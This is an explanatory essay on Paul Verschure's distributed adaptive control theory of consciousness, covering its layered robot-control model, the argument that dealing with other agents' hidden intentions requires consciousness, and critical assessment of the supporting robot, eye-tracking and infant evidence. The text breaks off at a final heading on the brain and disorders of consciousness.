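# Paul Verschure's 2016 theory of synthetic consciousness

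## The 2016 paper and the control theory behind it

The distributed adaptive control theory of consciousness (DACtoc) aims to explain what consciousness does for an animal and how a brain produces it. Paul Verschure, a psychologist who builds robots to test ideas about the brain, set it out in 2016 in "Synthetic consciousness: the distributed adaptive control perspective", published in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*. He argues that consciousness evolved to help animals cope with facts they cannot sense directly, above all the intentions of other animals. In his theory, fast unconscious processes control the body from moment to moment, and consciousness follows after a delay and corrects those processes for the future. He proposes to test the theory by building a conscious machine.

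DACtoc extends an older theory, distributed adaptive control (DAC), which treats the brain as a layered system that keeps body and world in balance through action. In *The Distributed Adaptive Control Theory of the Mind and Brain* (2017), Verschure dated DAC to 1991 and its first physical robots to about two years later, so the consciousness paper came after some 25 years of work on control.

### Verschure and the 2016 paper

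Verschure, born in 1962, took his doctorate in psychology and then worked at the Neurosciences Institute and the Salk Institute in San Diego, according to the profile *Paul Verschure* by ICREA, the Catalan research institution where he held a professorship. Radboud University's *Paul Verschure appointed as professor of neuroengineering* reports that he joined the Institute of Neuroinformatics at ETH Zurich in 1996, founded his own group there, and took up his post in Barcelona in 2006. By the time of the paper, the group had about 25 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. According to ICREA, they built computer models of particular brain regions, used robots and avatars as bodies for the models, and developed applications of both, including treatment for patients recovering from brain damage. He later moved to a chair in the Netherlands, and Radboud University announced that he would leave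 it on 1 November 2024.

The article appeared in "The major synthetic evolutionary transitions", a theme issue that the complexity scientist Ricard Solé edited. Biologists speak of a major transition when independent units come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole, or when organisms gain a new way to pass on information. Multicellular bodies, insect colonies and language are the usual examples. A synthetic transition is one that researchers produce in a laboratory or a computer, and *Synthetic Transitions* (Solé, 2016) covers examples from synthetic cells to synthetic minds. Verschure's paper concerns synthetic minds. He calls human consciousness the ultimate evolutionary transition because, he argues, it makes people independent of evolved dispositions.

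The paper addresses how to study first-person experience from outside in a way that other people can check, what consciousness is for, and what physical process realizes it.

### The hard problem and the existing theories

The first question is based on what the philosopher David Chalmers named the hard problem in 1995. Scientists can explain an ability, such as telling red from green, by describing the mechanism behind it in enough detail. Chalmers argued that this method is not enough to explain experience. Someone could know every step between the light from a tomato and a person saying "red" and still ask why any of those steps feels like something to that person, and describing another mechanism would not answer the question.

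Researchers still disagree about what kind of answer to look for. The theories covered in Kuhn's *A landscape of consciousness* (2024) range from physicalist to nonphysicalist. Dennett (2018), in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, wanted to drop the problem altogether, calling it a chimera that distracts from a better question: once some content reaches consciousness, "then what happens?" Verschure's second question is close to Dennett's, and DACtoc's definite answer is that conscious content changes how unconscious processes will act next time.

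Verschure still takes the hard problem seriously, but he treats it as a problem of method. Nobody can inspect an animal's experience directly, but the builder of an artificial agent can record all its internal states and its whole history. Verschure proposes to read the agent's experience from that record, a procedure he calls quale parsing. The idea that building is a way to understand the mind predates the 2016 paper. In the opening chapter of Verschure and Duff's *DAC Distributed Adaptive Control*, Verschure and the roboticist Tony Prescott appeal to the Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico, who held that people understand only what they make. They also argue that the machine has to embody principles rather than copy the brain in ever finer detail, because a perfect copy would be as hard to understand as the original.

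Two theories dominated the field Verschure was entering. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, holds that many specialised unconscious processes compete for access to a shared workspace, and that a content becomes conscious when it gains access and the brain broadcasts it to the other processes. Verschure complains that brain anatomy constrains the theory too little. This complaint has more force against Baars's original theory than against the later neuronal version. *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* (2023) ties the workspace to specific circuits, proposing that in ancestral fish a single network served as both the workspace and a memory for events.

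In integrated information theory, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi starts from features of experience and infers what a physical system must be like to have them. The system's parts must affect one another so thoroughly that the whole has causal powers the parts lack separately. By Verschure's standards, the theory falls short on function, because measuring how conscious a system is doesn't explain what the system gains by being conscious. Defenders can reply that they never promised a function. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2015) instead wanted to explain why the cerebral cortex gives rise to consciousness while the cerebellum, which has even more neurons, does not.

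Verschure nonetheless borrows from both. He draws five features from existing theories and calls them the GePe principles, for "grounded enactive predictive experience":

1. Experience belongs to a self that has a body and lives among others. This comes from theories that begin with the self, such as those of the neurologist Antonio Damasio and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger.
2. What an agent experiences depends partly on how it moves and how its senses respond to the movement. The source is the sensorimotor theory of Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, who regard seeing as a skill of exploration.
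3. Experience stays coherent as long as the agent's predictions about the results of its actions match what happens. Here Verschure draws on Germund Hesslow's simulation theory, which explains thinking as action that stops short of the muscles, with the brain supplying the expected sensations.
4. Each experience is one out of an enormous number of possible ones, and yet it comes as a single whole. This is integrated information theory's contribution.
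5. One continuous conscious scene rests on a large number of unconscious processes running side by side. This is global workspace theory's.

These five do not fit together easily. O'Regan and Noë locate experience in the interaction between an agent and its surroundings, whereas Tononi locates it entirely in the causal structure inside the system. Verschure treats the five as complementary, which is reasonable only if a single system could have all of them. He proposes DAC as the groundwork for such a system.

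### The brain as a control system

DAC takes its idea of the brain from the nineteenth-century physiologists Claude Bernard and Ivan Pavlov. A control system compares the current state of something with the state it should be in and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. For Verschure, the brain maintains the integrity of the organism itself, which decays unless the animal keeps meeting its needs. He therefore gives little weight to the comparison of brains with computers. Brains do process information, but he regards this as a description of the machinery they use to produce action. He also departs from ordinary engineering, which separates the controller from the plant it controls, by treating the body as part of the controller.

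To act, an animal must work out *how*, which depends on *why* (which need is pressing), *what* (which object would meet it), *where* the object is and *when* to move. Verschure, Pennartz and Pezzulo (2014), in *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, call this combined problem H4W. Their example is a rat that must go to the northeast corner of its box and push a lever, but only after a signal. If there are other agents in the world, the animal must also work out *who*, and the problem becomes H5W.

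DAC has four layers. The somatic layer is the body, the reactive layer holds reflexes, the adaptive layer learns, and the contextual layer remembers and plans. Some accounts list only three, because they treat the body as the thing the other layers control. Three columns cut across the layers. One covers states of the world, another covers states of the self, and the third covers action, which connects the other two. The scheme is general enough that *Distributed Adaptive Control* (2020) proposes it for running a robotic recycling plant. But DAC is usually tested on foraging, and a foraging example is the easiest way to understand the layers and columns. Suppose a small wheeled robot has to keep itself charged in a walled arena, where a few lamps mark the charging points and coloured patches cover parts of the floor.

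| Layer | World | Self | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somatic | Camera, light sensor, bumper | Battery charge, damage | Wheels |
| Reactive | A collision, a lamp close by | Drives for energy and safety | Turn away, approach |
| Adaptive | Learned categories, such as "red patch" | The value of each category | Learned turns |
| Contextual | Remembered series of patches | Goals, a record of its own past | Plans |

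### One robot through four layers

The somatic layer gives the robot sensors, wheels and needs. Its battery runs down, and collisions damage it. These needs determine what counts as good or bad for the layers above. In most machine learning, a programmer attaches a reward to states of the outside world. In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence through Distributed Adaptive Control*, Moulin-Frier, Sanchez-Fibla and colleagues (2017) argue that reward should come from changes in several internal variables as the body interacts with its environment. For this robot, the same lamp is very rewarding when the battery is low and barely rewarding when the battery is full.

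The reactive layer connects needs to reflexes, such as turning away from a collision or steering towards a lamp within range. Each need has its own behaviour system, which uses what Verschure and colleagues call an affordance gradient, a sort of internal landscape in which home attracts and a predator repels. The system compares the value it senses at the robot's position with the target value and moves the robot in the direction that reduces the difference.

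Two systems can conflict. If the nearest lamp stands in an exposed part of the arena, the energy system drives the robot forward and the safety system drives it back. Averaging the two would leave the robot stuck halfway, so DAC lets one system override the other, and a further controller sets how much weight each receives. This controller is *allostatic*, meaning that it shifts the targets and priorities of several systems as circumstances change, whereas a homeostatic system holds one variable near a fixed target. As the battery drains, the controller lowers the level of safety that the robot must maintain, and the robot crosses the open floor.

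A robot with only these two layers can survive, but it finds lamps by blundering into range of them.

**Learned associations.** Suppose that red patches tend to lie next to lamps. The reactive layer does not respond to red patches, but the adaptive layer learns to link them with lamps by classical conditioning, the process by which Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a signal for food. Whenever a lamp triggers the approach reflex, the reflex also serves as a teaching signal, and the sight of red that preceded it comes to trigger the approach by itself. The robot can then use its camera to steer from a distance towards lamps it has not yet detected.

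What drives this learning is error in prediction. According to Verschure, the layer's learning rule captures a law that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner formulated in 1972, usually written as

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i\,\beta\,\Big(\lambda - \sum_j V_j\Big)$$

Here $V_i$ is the strength of the link between stimulus $i$ and the outcome, $\lambda$ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, the sum runs over all the stimuli present, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta$ set the speed of learning. The term in brackets measures surprise. If a red patch already fully predicts the lamp, this term is zero, and a blue patch later shown beside the red one gains no strength, however often the two appear together.

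The adaptive layer links events only up to about a second apart, the range in which most classical conditioning works. It can turn the robot towards a red patch in view, but it has no way to find a lamp that lies three patches away and round a corner.

The contextual layer stores sequences of perceptions and movements in two memories, one short-term and one long-term. As the robot drives, the adaptive layer keeps predicting what the sensors will register. When the average gap between prediction and reality falls below a threshold, the contextual layer stores a *segment*, which pairs the predicted perception with the movement the robot was making. The threshold keeps the robot from memorising a scene that its adaptive layer cannot yet recognise. Short-term memory holds the segments in the order they occurred, for example green patch, turn left; blue patch, straight on; red patch, turn right.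 If the robot then reaches a lamp, the contextual layer moves the whole series into long-term memory, labels it with the goal and whether the outcome was good or bad, and clears short-term memory. It also stores sequences that end in punishment, as things to avoid.

The stored sequences take over only when no lamp or obstacle is near enough to set off a reflex or a learned response. The contextual layer then compares the current perception with every segment in long-term memory and weighs each segment by four factors: how well it matches, whether it follows the previously active segment, how close it is to the goal, and how good or bad that goal was. The robot's next movement is a weighted sum of the movements in the active segments. Those segments then make their successors more likely to be chosen, so a single green patch can set the robot off along the whole route.

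Verschure and Philipp Althaus showed in 2003 that this procedure amounts to choosing the action $a$ with the highest expected gain,

$$\langle g \rangle_a = \sum_n G(s_n, a)\,P(s_n \mid r)$$

where $r$ is what the adaptive layer currently perceives, $P(s_n \mid r)$ is the probability that the robot is in the remembered situation $s_n$, and $G(s_n, a)$ is the gain from taking action $a$ if it is. That makes the robot rational in the sense of Bayesian decision theory, but the result is narrower than it sounds. The gains come from the robot's own labelled memories. A robot that has only ever reached the lamp by a roundabout route can score as optimal while it follows that route, with a shortcut lying undiscovered next to it.

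The fourth layer adds the ability to act toward a goal rather than only from habit. Verschure and colleagues illustrate this with a standard experiment on rats. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then pair the same food with a treatment that causes nausea. An animal acting only from habit would keep pressing the lever when returned to it. Rats can hold back, which means that they represent the outcome of the action and its current value to them.

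Moulin-Frier and colleagues use the same layers to classify well-known artificial intelligence systems. Deep Q-learning, which DeepMind used to train programs to play Atari games from screen pixels, covers the adaptive layer because it forms categories, attaches values to them and selects actions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, adds planning, a function of the contextual layer, by searching through possible moves. Neither system has internal needs to regulate, so both lack the two bottom layers, from which DAC derives all value.

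The contextual layer contains a model of the task and a model of the self, which monitors the robot's own performance and builds an autobiographical memory. The self-model has little use in this arena. A robot foraging alone can manage without one because the lamps and patches don't move, so a good route stays good. That would change if a second robot were looking for the same lamps, because the value of every stored route would then depend on what the other robot was about to do.

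## The argument that living among other agents requires consciousness

Verschure's argument about consciousness starts from the difference between acting alone (the H4W problem) and acting among other agents (the H5W problem). For example, a robot that shares its arena with another robot can drive to a lamp exactly as it did the day before and find the other robot already there.

An agent has to answer the W questions before it can find a procedure that will reach its goal (the "how"). Verschure and colleagues defined the four that arise in a purely physical world and set "who" aside. *The Morphospace of Consciousness* (Arsiwalla, Solé and colleagues, 2023), which Verschure co-wrote, defined all five.

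| Question | What the agent must settle | In the arena |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Which need, drive or goal to act on | The battery is low |
| What | Which objects bear on the goal, and what it can do with them | A lamp charges the battery |
| Where | The position of those objects, the layout of the space, and its own position | The lamp is round the corner from the red patch |
| When | The order and timing of its movements, as the world and its own state change | It must arrive before the battery runs out |
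| Who | The mental states of other agents, and what they will do next | The other robot may want the same lamp |

The question of "who" makes the answers to the other questions less stable, because other agents respond to the robot. A lamp stays where it is whatever the robot does, but a rival may speed up when it sees the robot coming, so the robot's approach changes the behaviour it is trying to predict. The robot could best predict that behaviour from the rival's intentions, but these are hidden, so it has to infer them from the rival's position, posture and sound.

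An agent could try to learn how others behave from statistics alone. Arsiwalla and colleagues accept that this works in small groups, and they mention robots that learned shared names for things through repeated interaction. As the number of agents grows, though, this learning soon demands more memory and computation than an animal has. Inferring intentions avoids this problem, because an animal that knows another is hungry can predict movements it has never seen that individual make. Arsiwalla and colleagues say that the mechanisms of consciousness enable such inference. That claim needs its own argument, since a brain might infer hunger in another animal without experiencing anything.

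Verschure (2026), in *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, dates the change from H4W to H5W to the Cambrian explosion, about 540 million years ago, when most of the major animal groups appear in the fossil record. The first agents that mattered to one another were predators and prey, and the pressure increased later in social species. His 2016 paper places the origin of consciousness in the same period and proposes that consciousness then allowed stable communities of many agents to form. Fossils can support the claim about predators and prey, because they preserve eyes, armour and signs of hunting, but they can't show whether an animal inferred an intention. The Cambrian date is therefore evidence of when the problem of dealing with other agents appeared, and dating consciousness to the same time assumes that consciousness was the solution.

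### From hidden intentions to norms

In Verschure's theory, the brain deals with hidden states by running many unconscious simulations at once. When another animal approaches, one simulation might treat it as a rival for food and another as a passer-by, while others cover what the animal itself could do.

In Verschure's theory, these simulations start from the intentionality prior, a built-in assumption that new events are caused by agents with intentions. An animal with this assumption will sometimes mistake the wind for a predator, but missing a real predator would be far worse. The prior also makes prediction easier, because a single guess about what another animal wants covers many possible movements. Verschure distinguishes it from theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think, which he believes comes later and depends on the prior. He sees an early sign of the prior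 in animals that freeze when a predator threatens. This is weak evidence, because a reflex to a large, fast-growing shadow would produce the same behaviour. His evidence from infants, who respond to the intention behind an action as well as its result, is more relevant.

The brain can run many simulations, but it has only one body. It can prepare to advance and to retreat at the same time, but the animal can do only one of them and experiences only one outcome, such as being bitten by a stranger it approached. The brain has to use that outcome to adjust many processes, most of which had no influence on what the animal did. The guess that the stranger was friendly might have been wrong, or it might have been sensible and the approach clumsy. The simulation of retreating was never tested, because the animal did not retreat. Working out which processes to credit or blame is the credit assignment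 problem, and the notes to the podcast episode *Paul Verschure on consciousness and distributed adaptive control* summarise his theory as the proposal that the unified conscious scene solves it.

The solution depends on what Verschure calls a virtualization memory, a short-lived memory that holds a simulation of the agent and its surroundings, separate from events as they happen. It turns the parallel simulations into one sequence, in which a single self acted, another agent responded, and a result followed. For Verschure, this sequence is conscious experience. That would explain why we experience one thing after another although the brain does many things at once.

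The brain extracts norms from the sequence. Verschure uses "norm" for any rule about how to act that an agent draws from experience, so a norm needn't be moral or stated. Other agents convey norms through their actions, and an animal may learn one by watching others fight. The brain then projects the norm back onto the unconscious simulation and control processes as value. This changes what those processes treat as good or bad, while they continue to control the body as before.

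### A worked example

In this invented example, forager A finds forager B eating from a pile of fruit. A has three guesses about B's intention. A can walk up and eat, which is worth 6 if B leaves it alone and −6 if B bites, or wait for leftovers, which are worth 2.

| A's guess | Weight before | Chance of a bite if the guess is right | Weight after a bite |
|---|---|---|---|
| B will share | 50% | 10% | 17% |
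| B will defend the fruit | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| B is about to leave | 20% | 5% | 3% |

Combining the middle columns gives a 30% chance of a bite, so walking up has an expected value of 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 6 = 2.4. A also has a weak norm against approaching food that another animal is eating, which lowers this by 0.2 to 2.2. That is still better than waiting, so A's fast unconscious control walks it up to the fruit, and B bites A.

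A now revises its guesses by Bayes' rule, multiplying each guess's weight by the chance of a bite under that guess and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. The weight of the guess that B defends its food rises from 30% to 80%, and walking up to B again would have a negative value. On Verschure's theory, A also becomes conscious of the episode as a single sequence in which it approached while B was eating and B bit it. A uses this sequence to strengthen the norm, raising the penalty for approaching occupied food from 0.2 to 1.

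The next day A meets a stranger, C, at another pile. What A learned about B's intentions doesn't help it predict C, so its guesses start again at 50, 30 and 20%. But the norm carries over, so walking up is now worth 2.4 − 1 = 1.4. That is less than the leftovers are worth, and A waits without having to think about yesterday.

Waiting may be a mistake. If the original guesses about strangers were accurate, A has given up an expected 2.4 for a certain 2 because of one bad experience. The stronger norm is an improvement only if B's bite was evidence about how animals generally behave around food. An agent that extracts norms therefore has to judge how far each one applies, which is a second credit assignment problem.

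### Norms and human evolution

In DAC, value begins with the needs of the body. A norm adds value that comes from an agent's history with others, and this can conflict with inherited value, as when agent A is hungry but stands back from the fruit. Verschure builds on this when he claims that human consciousness is the ultimate evolutionary transition, and he argues that independence from evolved dispositions leads to a "post-biological Anthropocene". A hunger striker would fit this account, because he or she acts on a political norm against one of the strongest bodily needs.

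In 2026 Verschure argued that two earlier transitions, language and human society, also required virtualization. Norms resemble a major transition in one respect, because they give people a new way to pass on information. But people pass them on mostly through language and teaching, so it is hard to say how much of the change is due to consciousness. On his account, norms also make people only partly independent of their evolved dispositions, because extracting norms depends on the intentionality prior, which he regards as hardwired.

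### Why consciousness can arrive late

In 1983 the physiologist Benjamin Libet and colleagues published an experiment in which people flexed a wrist whenever they felt like it and used a fast clock to note when they first felt the urge. A build-up of electrical activity in the brain, called the readiness potential, began roughly half a second before the movement. Participants reported feeling the urge only about a fifth of a second before they moved. Many scientists concluded that the brain had already decided and that the conscious intention did nothing.

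Researchers have since questioned whether the readiness potential marks a decision. Random fluctuations can produce a similar curve when experimenters align many trials to the moment of movement and average them, although others dispute that explanation. Verschure rejects the assumption that consciousness has to trigger a movement in order to matter, so his argument doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. In his account, unconscious control prepares the wrist movement and releases it within 20 to 50 milliseconds, and the urge is how the person becomes aware of the preparation. Consciousness then evaluates the action, and its evaluation affects later actions.

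His 2026 paper goes further by making the delay a requirement. He argues that an agent cannot match an action against a norm in real time, so the comparison has to come afterwards, in what he calls a "retrospection-for-prospection loop".

People seem to apply norms in the middle of an action. A guest reaches for the last slice of cake, notices that the host hasn't had any, and pulls back. Verschure's theory can accommodate this. The guest learned the norm long ago, and it already acts as a value in unconscious control, so it can stop the hand without conscious intervention. Only the evaluation of the new episode has to wait until after the action.

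This much is persuasive, because A couldn't blame its approach for the bite before B had bitten. But all learning from outcomes has to wait for the outcome, including learning by the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which operates in the adaptive layer, where no consciousness is needed. The delay argument therefore removes one reason for thinking that consciousness is useless, but doesn't explain why the late process should be conscious. Libet's experiment can't settle the question, since flexing a wrist on a whim involves no other agent and no norm.

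### Could an unconscious system do the same?

A short computer program could carry out every calculation in the example of A and B, and few people would think the program conscious. Velmans (2022), in *Functional theories can describe many features of conscious phenomenology*, raises this difficulty for functional theories in general, without discussing Verschure's. He asks what it is about a certain function that would suddenly create consciousness, if there was none before the function evolved. He was responding to a proposal that a conscious point of view depends on a particular geometry for locating oneself in space. He points out that a guided missile can compute its position in the surrounding terrain in sophisticated ways and still be unconscious. Velmans accepts that functions affect what experience is like, and that an animal without language has no verbal thoughts. But he argues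 that theorists confuse the conditions for a form of consciousness with the conditions for any consciousness at all.

Credit assignment is vulnerable to this objection because engineers already have a method for it. Backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, calculates how much each connection in a network, which may have billions, contributed to an error. A defender of Verschure can rightly reply that an animal's problem is much harder. The engineer defines the error in advance and can trace its causes exactly, whereas an animal has to derive good and bad from its own needs and guess at other agents' intentions, which it cannot observe. These differences make the calculation harder, but they do not explain why performing it would involve experience.

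The best reply in Verschure's own work is to make a weaker claim. Arsiwalla and colleagues concede that agents in many kinds of repeated game develop complex behaviour without consciousness. They claim only that the mechanisms of biological consciousness give organisms a competitive advantage in complex social environments. On this version, consciousness may be how animals assign credit even if something else could do it, just as birds fly with feathers although bats fly without them. This position is coherent, and the existence of backpropagation doesn't refute it. But it gives up the claim that life among other agents *requires* consciousness. It also makes Verschure's plan to build a conscious machine harder, because a robot could cope very well with other agents without being conscious.

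Verschure has no answer to Velmans's question of why this function should come with experience. He comes closest in the 2026 paper, where he traces how agents became separate from their surroundings back to the first living cells, and adds that a single cell maintains a boundary but does not infer the intentions of others. This describes how the function could have developed gradually, but experience could have appeared at any point in that process, or not at all. Velmans avoids the problem by supposing that consciousness has existed in some primordial form since the universe began, and he admits that this leaves its origin as mysterious as that of matter.

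### Experience without other agents

Someone who burns a hand while alone has a vivid experience but no one else's intentions to infer. Verschure might be able to explain this. His 2016 paper attributes hidden states "largely" to other agents and the self, so working out which of one's own movements led to the burn would count as inferring a hidden state. A system that evolved for dealing with others could also keep running when nobody else is there.

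The problem with the first explanation is that it makes other agents less important. If an animal's own hidden states are enough to create a credit assignment problem, an animal living alone has that problem too. Verschure goes further in this direction in his 2026 paper, where he argues that the brain first divides experience into discrete states for the individual's own purposes, and that this division later served social coordination.

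Stibel (2026), in *From chemistry to cognition*, proposes that consciousness arises when an organism has to settle competing demands that affect its own survival, by making them comparable and reaching one binding decision. Other agents play no part in this account of its origin. DAC resolves such conflicts, like the foraging robot's between charging and safety, in the reactive layer, well below anything Verschure would call conscious. Stibel's theory therefore gives a hungry, frightened animal a reason to be conscious even when it has no other agents to consider, while Verschure's does not.

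It would be hard to find an animal on which to test this, because Verschure counts predators and prey as other agents, along with members of the same species. On that definition, almost every animal lives in an H5W world. Most octopuses live alone, for example, but they hunt and hide, so Verschure can say that they too face hidden intentions. His theory can then allow for consciousness in solitary species, but a comparison of solitary and social species can no longer be evidence against it.

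The biologist Tecumseh Fitch (2022), in *Why evolve consciousness?*, proposed a credit assignment theory that does not require other agents. Fitch also starts from a brain that computes many possible actions in parallel and a body that performs one. Each local group of neurons needs information about whether the body performed the action it helped to compute. Otherwise, the group would learn from outcomes it had nothing to do with. Fitch suggests that consciousness is the brain-wide feedback that supplies this information. In his view, experience is single and serial because it picks out the one actual course of events from the many possible ones.

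This explains the unity of experience as well as Verschure's theory does, and with fewer assumptions. It also easily explains the burnt hand. But it has the same weakness on Velmans's question, since brains already send copies of motor commands to sensory areas without anyone being aware of them.

Verschure's best argument for the more complicated theory is that the bite is ambiguous. A knows that it walked up to the fruit, and Fitch's feedback would make that information available to every part of its brain. But A still has to decide whether B was defending the food or was merely startled, and it can't do so from a record of its own actions alone. Ambiguous outcomes are common in the physical world too. A branch may break because it was rotten or because the animal on it was too heavy. Unlike a branch, however, B adjusts its behaviour to what A does next, and Verschure's case for making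 consciousness social depends on how much harder this makes the learning.

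## Evidence from robots, human experiments and the brain

Verschure and his colleagues have mostly tested parts of the theory other than its social claim. They built robots that forage, tracked students' eyes as circles bounced around a screen, and recorded from electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy. A direct test of the social claim would vary the intentions of other agents and measure what a subject becomes aware of.

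### Robots that explore like rats

Verschure wants a model of the mind to fit anatomy, physiology and behaviour together, because each alone leaves too much open. Many mechanisms could get a robot to a lamp, and a wiring diagram of the brain doesn't show whether the circuit would keep an animal fed. Verschure and colleagues predict that the adaptive layer's one-second limit comes from the time constants of learning loops through the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that fine-tunes movement. The model would be wrong if those loops ran on a different timescale, even if the robot still found the lamp.

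Sanchez-Fibla, Bernardet and colleagues (2010), in *Allostatic control for robot behavior regulation*, applied this method to exploration. They observed rats exploring freely, with a reward present, and with cues that predicted a reward. They used the rats' movements to estimate the parameters of an allostatic controller with as few subsystems as possible, then ran a simulated robot and a real one with the controller. The openness of the arena influenced where the rats went, and the robot reproduced the essential properties of their behaviour.

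This is decent evidence that a few competing drives can account for how a rat explores. The match is partly built in, because the researchers had fitted the controller to rats. A harder test would compare the robot with rats in a situation that wasn't used for the fitting. We can learn little about consciousness from the result. The controller belongs to the reactive layer, which Verschure regards as unconscious, but it made a robot explore like a rat, which he should count as conscious because he dates consciousness to the Cambrian. So we can't use this kind of resemblance to tell whether a machine is conscious. The three set-ups also varied rewards and cues, and left out the intentions of other animals.

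Ada, an interactive room, came closer to a social world. Verschure and Duff present it as one of the applications that validate DAC. More than half a million people visited Ada during its five months at the Swiss national exhibition in 2002. Pressure-sensitive floor tiles tracked the visitors, and the room used light and sound to attract or guide them. It therefore had to respond to many agents at once, all with hidden intentions. But a room can detect whether someone follows a light without representing what that person wants. Ada would be evidence for the social claim only if someone had compared a version that inferred visitors' intentions with one that only tracked their movements.

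### Reading experience from a record

Quale parsing is Verschure's proposal for getting from such machines to first-person experience. To apply it to the foraging robot, the builder could log every sensor reading, need, memory and motor command from startup. She would then pick a moment, such as when the camera faces a green patch, and list what is active: the learned category "green patch", a stored segment that pairs it with a left turn, and a strong drive for energy. Finally, she would trace each of these back through the log to its origin. The segment, for example, might have entered long-term memory on a run that ended at a lamp.

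She uses all this to describe the patch from the robot's perspective, as the start of a route to a charging point. Her description could be different for a second robot that receives the same camera image but has a different history. Other people can check the description because they have the same log and can intervene. For example, if they recharge the battery, the patch should attract the robot much less.

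However, Verschure doesn't think this robot experiences anything. In his view, DAC robots show all five GePe features but are not conscious, because they do not simulate hidden states. If he is right, the procedure describes an experience that never occurred. It can recover what a state is about, given the agent's needs and history, but we need other evidence to establish that the agent experiences anything.

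His verdict on the robots doesn't provide those grounds either. Inspecting a robot's software can show whether it simulates hidden states, but the claim that a robot without such simulations has no experience follows from the theory, and no measurement of the robots could have contradicted it. A follower of O'Regan and Noë's sensorimotor theory might be more willing to attribute experience to the same robots. Tononi and Koch would be less willing, because on their theory a digital computer experiences next to nothing even if it faithfully simulates a human brain. They would also deny that the robots have integration, the fourth GePe feature, in their theory's sense of the term.

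Researchers can do something similar to quale parsing with people, though far more crudely. In *Volitional learning promotes theta phase coding in the human hippocampus* (2021), Pacheco Estefan, Zucca and colleagues studied 13 epilepsy patients with a total of 392 electrodes in their brains. The patients moved around a virtual arena and studied images that appeared only when they reached certain red boxes. They steered themselves for half of the experiment, and for the other half were moved along a route another participant had chosen, with no control over the order or timing of the images. They later recognised 80% of the images from their own routes and 65% of the others.

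For each image, the researchers compared patterns of electrical activity during learning and during the memory test. From about 200 to 800 milliseconds after an image appeared, its two patterns resembled each other more than patterns for different images did. The resemblance was stronger for images that patients had found by steering themselves, and stronger for images they remembered confidently than for ones they had forgotten. Steering also strengthened a slow rhythm in the hippocampus, a structure important for remembering events. *Coordinated representational reinstatement in the human hippocampus and lateral temporal cortex* (2019), a study of 11 patients, had already linked the return of a memory to synchronised activity between the hippocampus and the temporal cortex.

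These results fit DAC, which ties memory closely to action. Unlike the robot, the patients could tell Pacheco Estefan and colleagues which images they recognised and how sure they were, so the researchers didn't need electrodes to know that the patients had experiences.

### Eyes that react to what people do not report

More direct evidence supports the claim that awareness arrives late and separately from fast control. In *Visual anticipation biases conscious decision making but not bottom-up visual processing*, Mathews, Cetnarski and Verschure (2015) asked 13 university students to watch ten identical circles that moved in straight lines and bounced off the edges of a screen. Every three to eight seconds, one circle jumped to a new position and continued in its original direction. The students pressed a button whenever they saw a jump, while an eye tracker followed their gaze. They were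 not told to hurry. They did this in silence, while reciting the alphabet aloud, and while reciting it backwards and skipping every other letter. Reciting made the task mentally harder without changing anything on the screen.

Mathews and colleagues counted a button press as a conscious detection, and a saccade (a rapid eye movement) towards the jump as a detection by the visual system. They called a saccade fast if it came within 250 milliseconds and slow if it came between 250 and 800 milliseconds.

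| | Silence | Alphabet | Backwards, skipping letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps that students reported (mean) | 86% | 80% | 67% |
| Time to press the button (mean) | 653 ms | 654 ms | 764 ms |
| Jumps that drew a fast saccade (median) | 6% | 8% | 9% |
| Jumps that drew a slow saccade (median) | 17% | 13% | 15% |
| Slow saccades with a button press afterwards (median) | 100% | 76% | 63% |

The extra work made students report fewer jumps, but it had no significant effect on how often their eyes moved towards one. When they were busy, they often looked towards a jump without reporting it.

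The researchers also mapped the region around each circle's expected position where jumps went undetected. This region grew for button presses when the students recited the alphabet, but did not change significantly for saccades. Mathews and colleagues conclude that predictions still shape the conscious scene when people are mentally busy, and that larger departures from those predictions go unnoticed. They modelled this with an algorithm that tracks moving objects, adding noise to represent the mental work. The noise enlarged the region, as in the students, but also made it more elongated, whereas the students' data showed no significant increase in elongation.

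The students didn't need to look at the jumps, so their eyes moved to few of them. Each condition lasted nine minutes and contained roughly a hundred jumps, so the figures for slow saccades rest on fewer than 20 events per student. A missing button press is also weak evidence that a student was unaware of a jump, since someone halfway through the alphabet in reverse may see a circle jump and fail to press. The 653 milliseconds doesn't measure when awareness began either, because it includes the time to decide and to move a finger.

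Mathews and colleagues argue that their results also support Verschure's claim that late awareness improves later control. The experiment shows that awareness and control dissociate under load, but it doesn't show that awareness improves control. To test for that, they would have had to check whether students' eyes reacted better after jumps the students had noticed than after jumps they had missed.

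### What infants know about intentions

The circles had no intentions, so the experiment doesn't test whether consciousness is for dealing with other agents. For that part of the theory, Verschure cites research on infants. In the best-known experiment, which Tanya Behne and colleagues published in 2005, an adult handed toys to an infant but sometimes teased the infant with a toy or accidentally dropped it. The infant didn't get the toy in either case, but nine-month-olds showed more impatience when the adult was unwilling to hand it over than when she was unable to. In other studies he cites, ten-month-olds judged how much someone valued a goal by how much effort that person made to reach it, and infants in their second year used the goals they had inferred to evaluate people who helped others.

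So infants infer intentions long before they can talk about them. The intentionality prior is a stronger claim, because it makes intention the default assumption. An infant could understand intentions well enough to tell teasing from an accident without assuming them by default. Behne and colleagues also found that six-month-olds did not distinguish the two. Verschure can answer that an inborn ability may take time to mature, as walking does. But by nine months an infant has also had a lot of practice with adults who hand things over. A better test would be to show infants an event with no clue to its cause and see what they assume.

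Verschure also draws on computational work which found that an observer can infer someone's intentions accurately only by assuming that the person acts rationally. This is a good reason to expect such a prior in any agent that has to predict others. But the same reasoning applies to a computer program, so it doesn't connect the prior with consciousness. The infant studies don't either, because they measured behavior, and infants can't report what they are aware of.

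### The brain and disorders of consciousness

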